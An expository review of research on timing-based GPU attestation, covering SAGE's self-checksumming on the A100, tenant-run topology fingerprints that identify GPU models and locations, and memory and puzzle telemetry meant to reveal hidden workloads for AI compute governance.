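Ordinary attestation relies on a key that the supplier put in the chip. A verifier can check some things without such a key by timing the chip, because extra work takes extra time. According to *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), earlier systems such as SWATT and Pioneer had a program read its own code in a pseudo-random order while a verifier measured how long this took.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to Nvidia's A100. A verifier on the main processor sends the GPU an unpredictable challenge. A program on the GPU then computes a checksum of its own code, starting from the challenge and using nearly all of the GPU's capacity. If an attacker has changed the code, the checksum is wrong, and adding instructions to correct it delays the answer.

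The researchers tested this by adding one do-nothing instruction to a loop of 428 instructions. The unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds. Even the fastest run with the extra instruction took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. They expected a false alarm about once in 200 runs, after which the verifier would repeat the check.

That result came from a version without self-modifying code, which SAGE needs to stop an attacker from running altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy. Adding it cut the GPU's utilisation to 75%, and the spare capacity makes inserted instructions harder to notice. Another version restored full utilisation, but the main processor then took 8 to 39 minutes to check the answer. Ivanov and colleagues think Nvidia could fix this with a small change to the chip.

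SAGE is designed for an attacker who controls the server's software. It trusts the GPU's hardware and firmware, and it excludes attacks that use undocumented GPU functions, which it treats as the manufacturer's responsibility. The prototype avoids relying on Nvidia's key but still relies on Intel, because the verifier runs in a protected area of an Intel processor. A correct answer in time shows that the customer's program is running unaltered, but not whether the firmware underneath contains a back door.

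*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses timing to identify the GPU itself. Its program, which any tenant can run, measures how many clock cycles each of the GPU's processing blocks needs to read from different parts of memory. The differences form a map of the chip. During six hours at full load on one GPU, a typical reading varied by only 0.09 cycles.

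The maps differ clearly between types of GPU. On a B200, which is made of two joined pieces of silicon, reading from the other piece took 30 cycles longer. An H200 showed two groups of 66 blocks with a 31-cycle penalty between them. An older V100 showed no such division, so a customer paying for a B200 could easily tell if a cloud company had supplied a V100 instead.

The evidence that a map can identify an individual chip is weaker. The program told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but they were different products with different numbers of blocks. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder case of telling apart two chips of the same model. If maps can do that, an owner could record each GPU's map on delivery and notice if somebody later swapped the chip. Alpay and Alpay also checked location by signal delay, placing the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejecting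 all 11 false locations they tried.

The paper states that its certificate does not prove the firmware's integrity. The times come from the GPU's own counter, which malicious firmware might be able to falsify. The map is also a set of numbers, not a signature, so a dishonest host that had recorded it might be able to replay it.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes tests meant to work even if neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. In one, an outside computer fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that uses it. If someone has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, the answer arrives late. In another, the GPU has to keep solving puzzles. On a small T4 GPU, running a language model at the same time delayed the solutions, and a 9-gigabyte model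 delayed them more than a 2-gigabyte one.

The researchers offer these measurements as indications of use, not proof. The measurements might reveal a GPU that was secretly doing a large amount of work for someone else. But a shut-down circuit waiting for its trigger uses almost no time or memory, so a GPU with one would solve the puzzles as quickly as a GPU without it.
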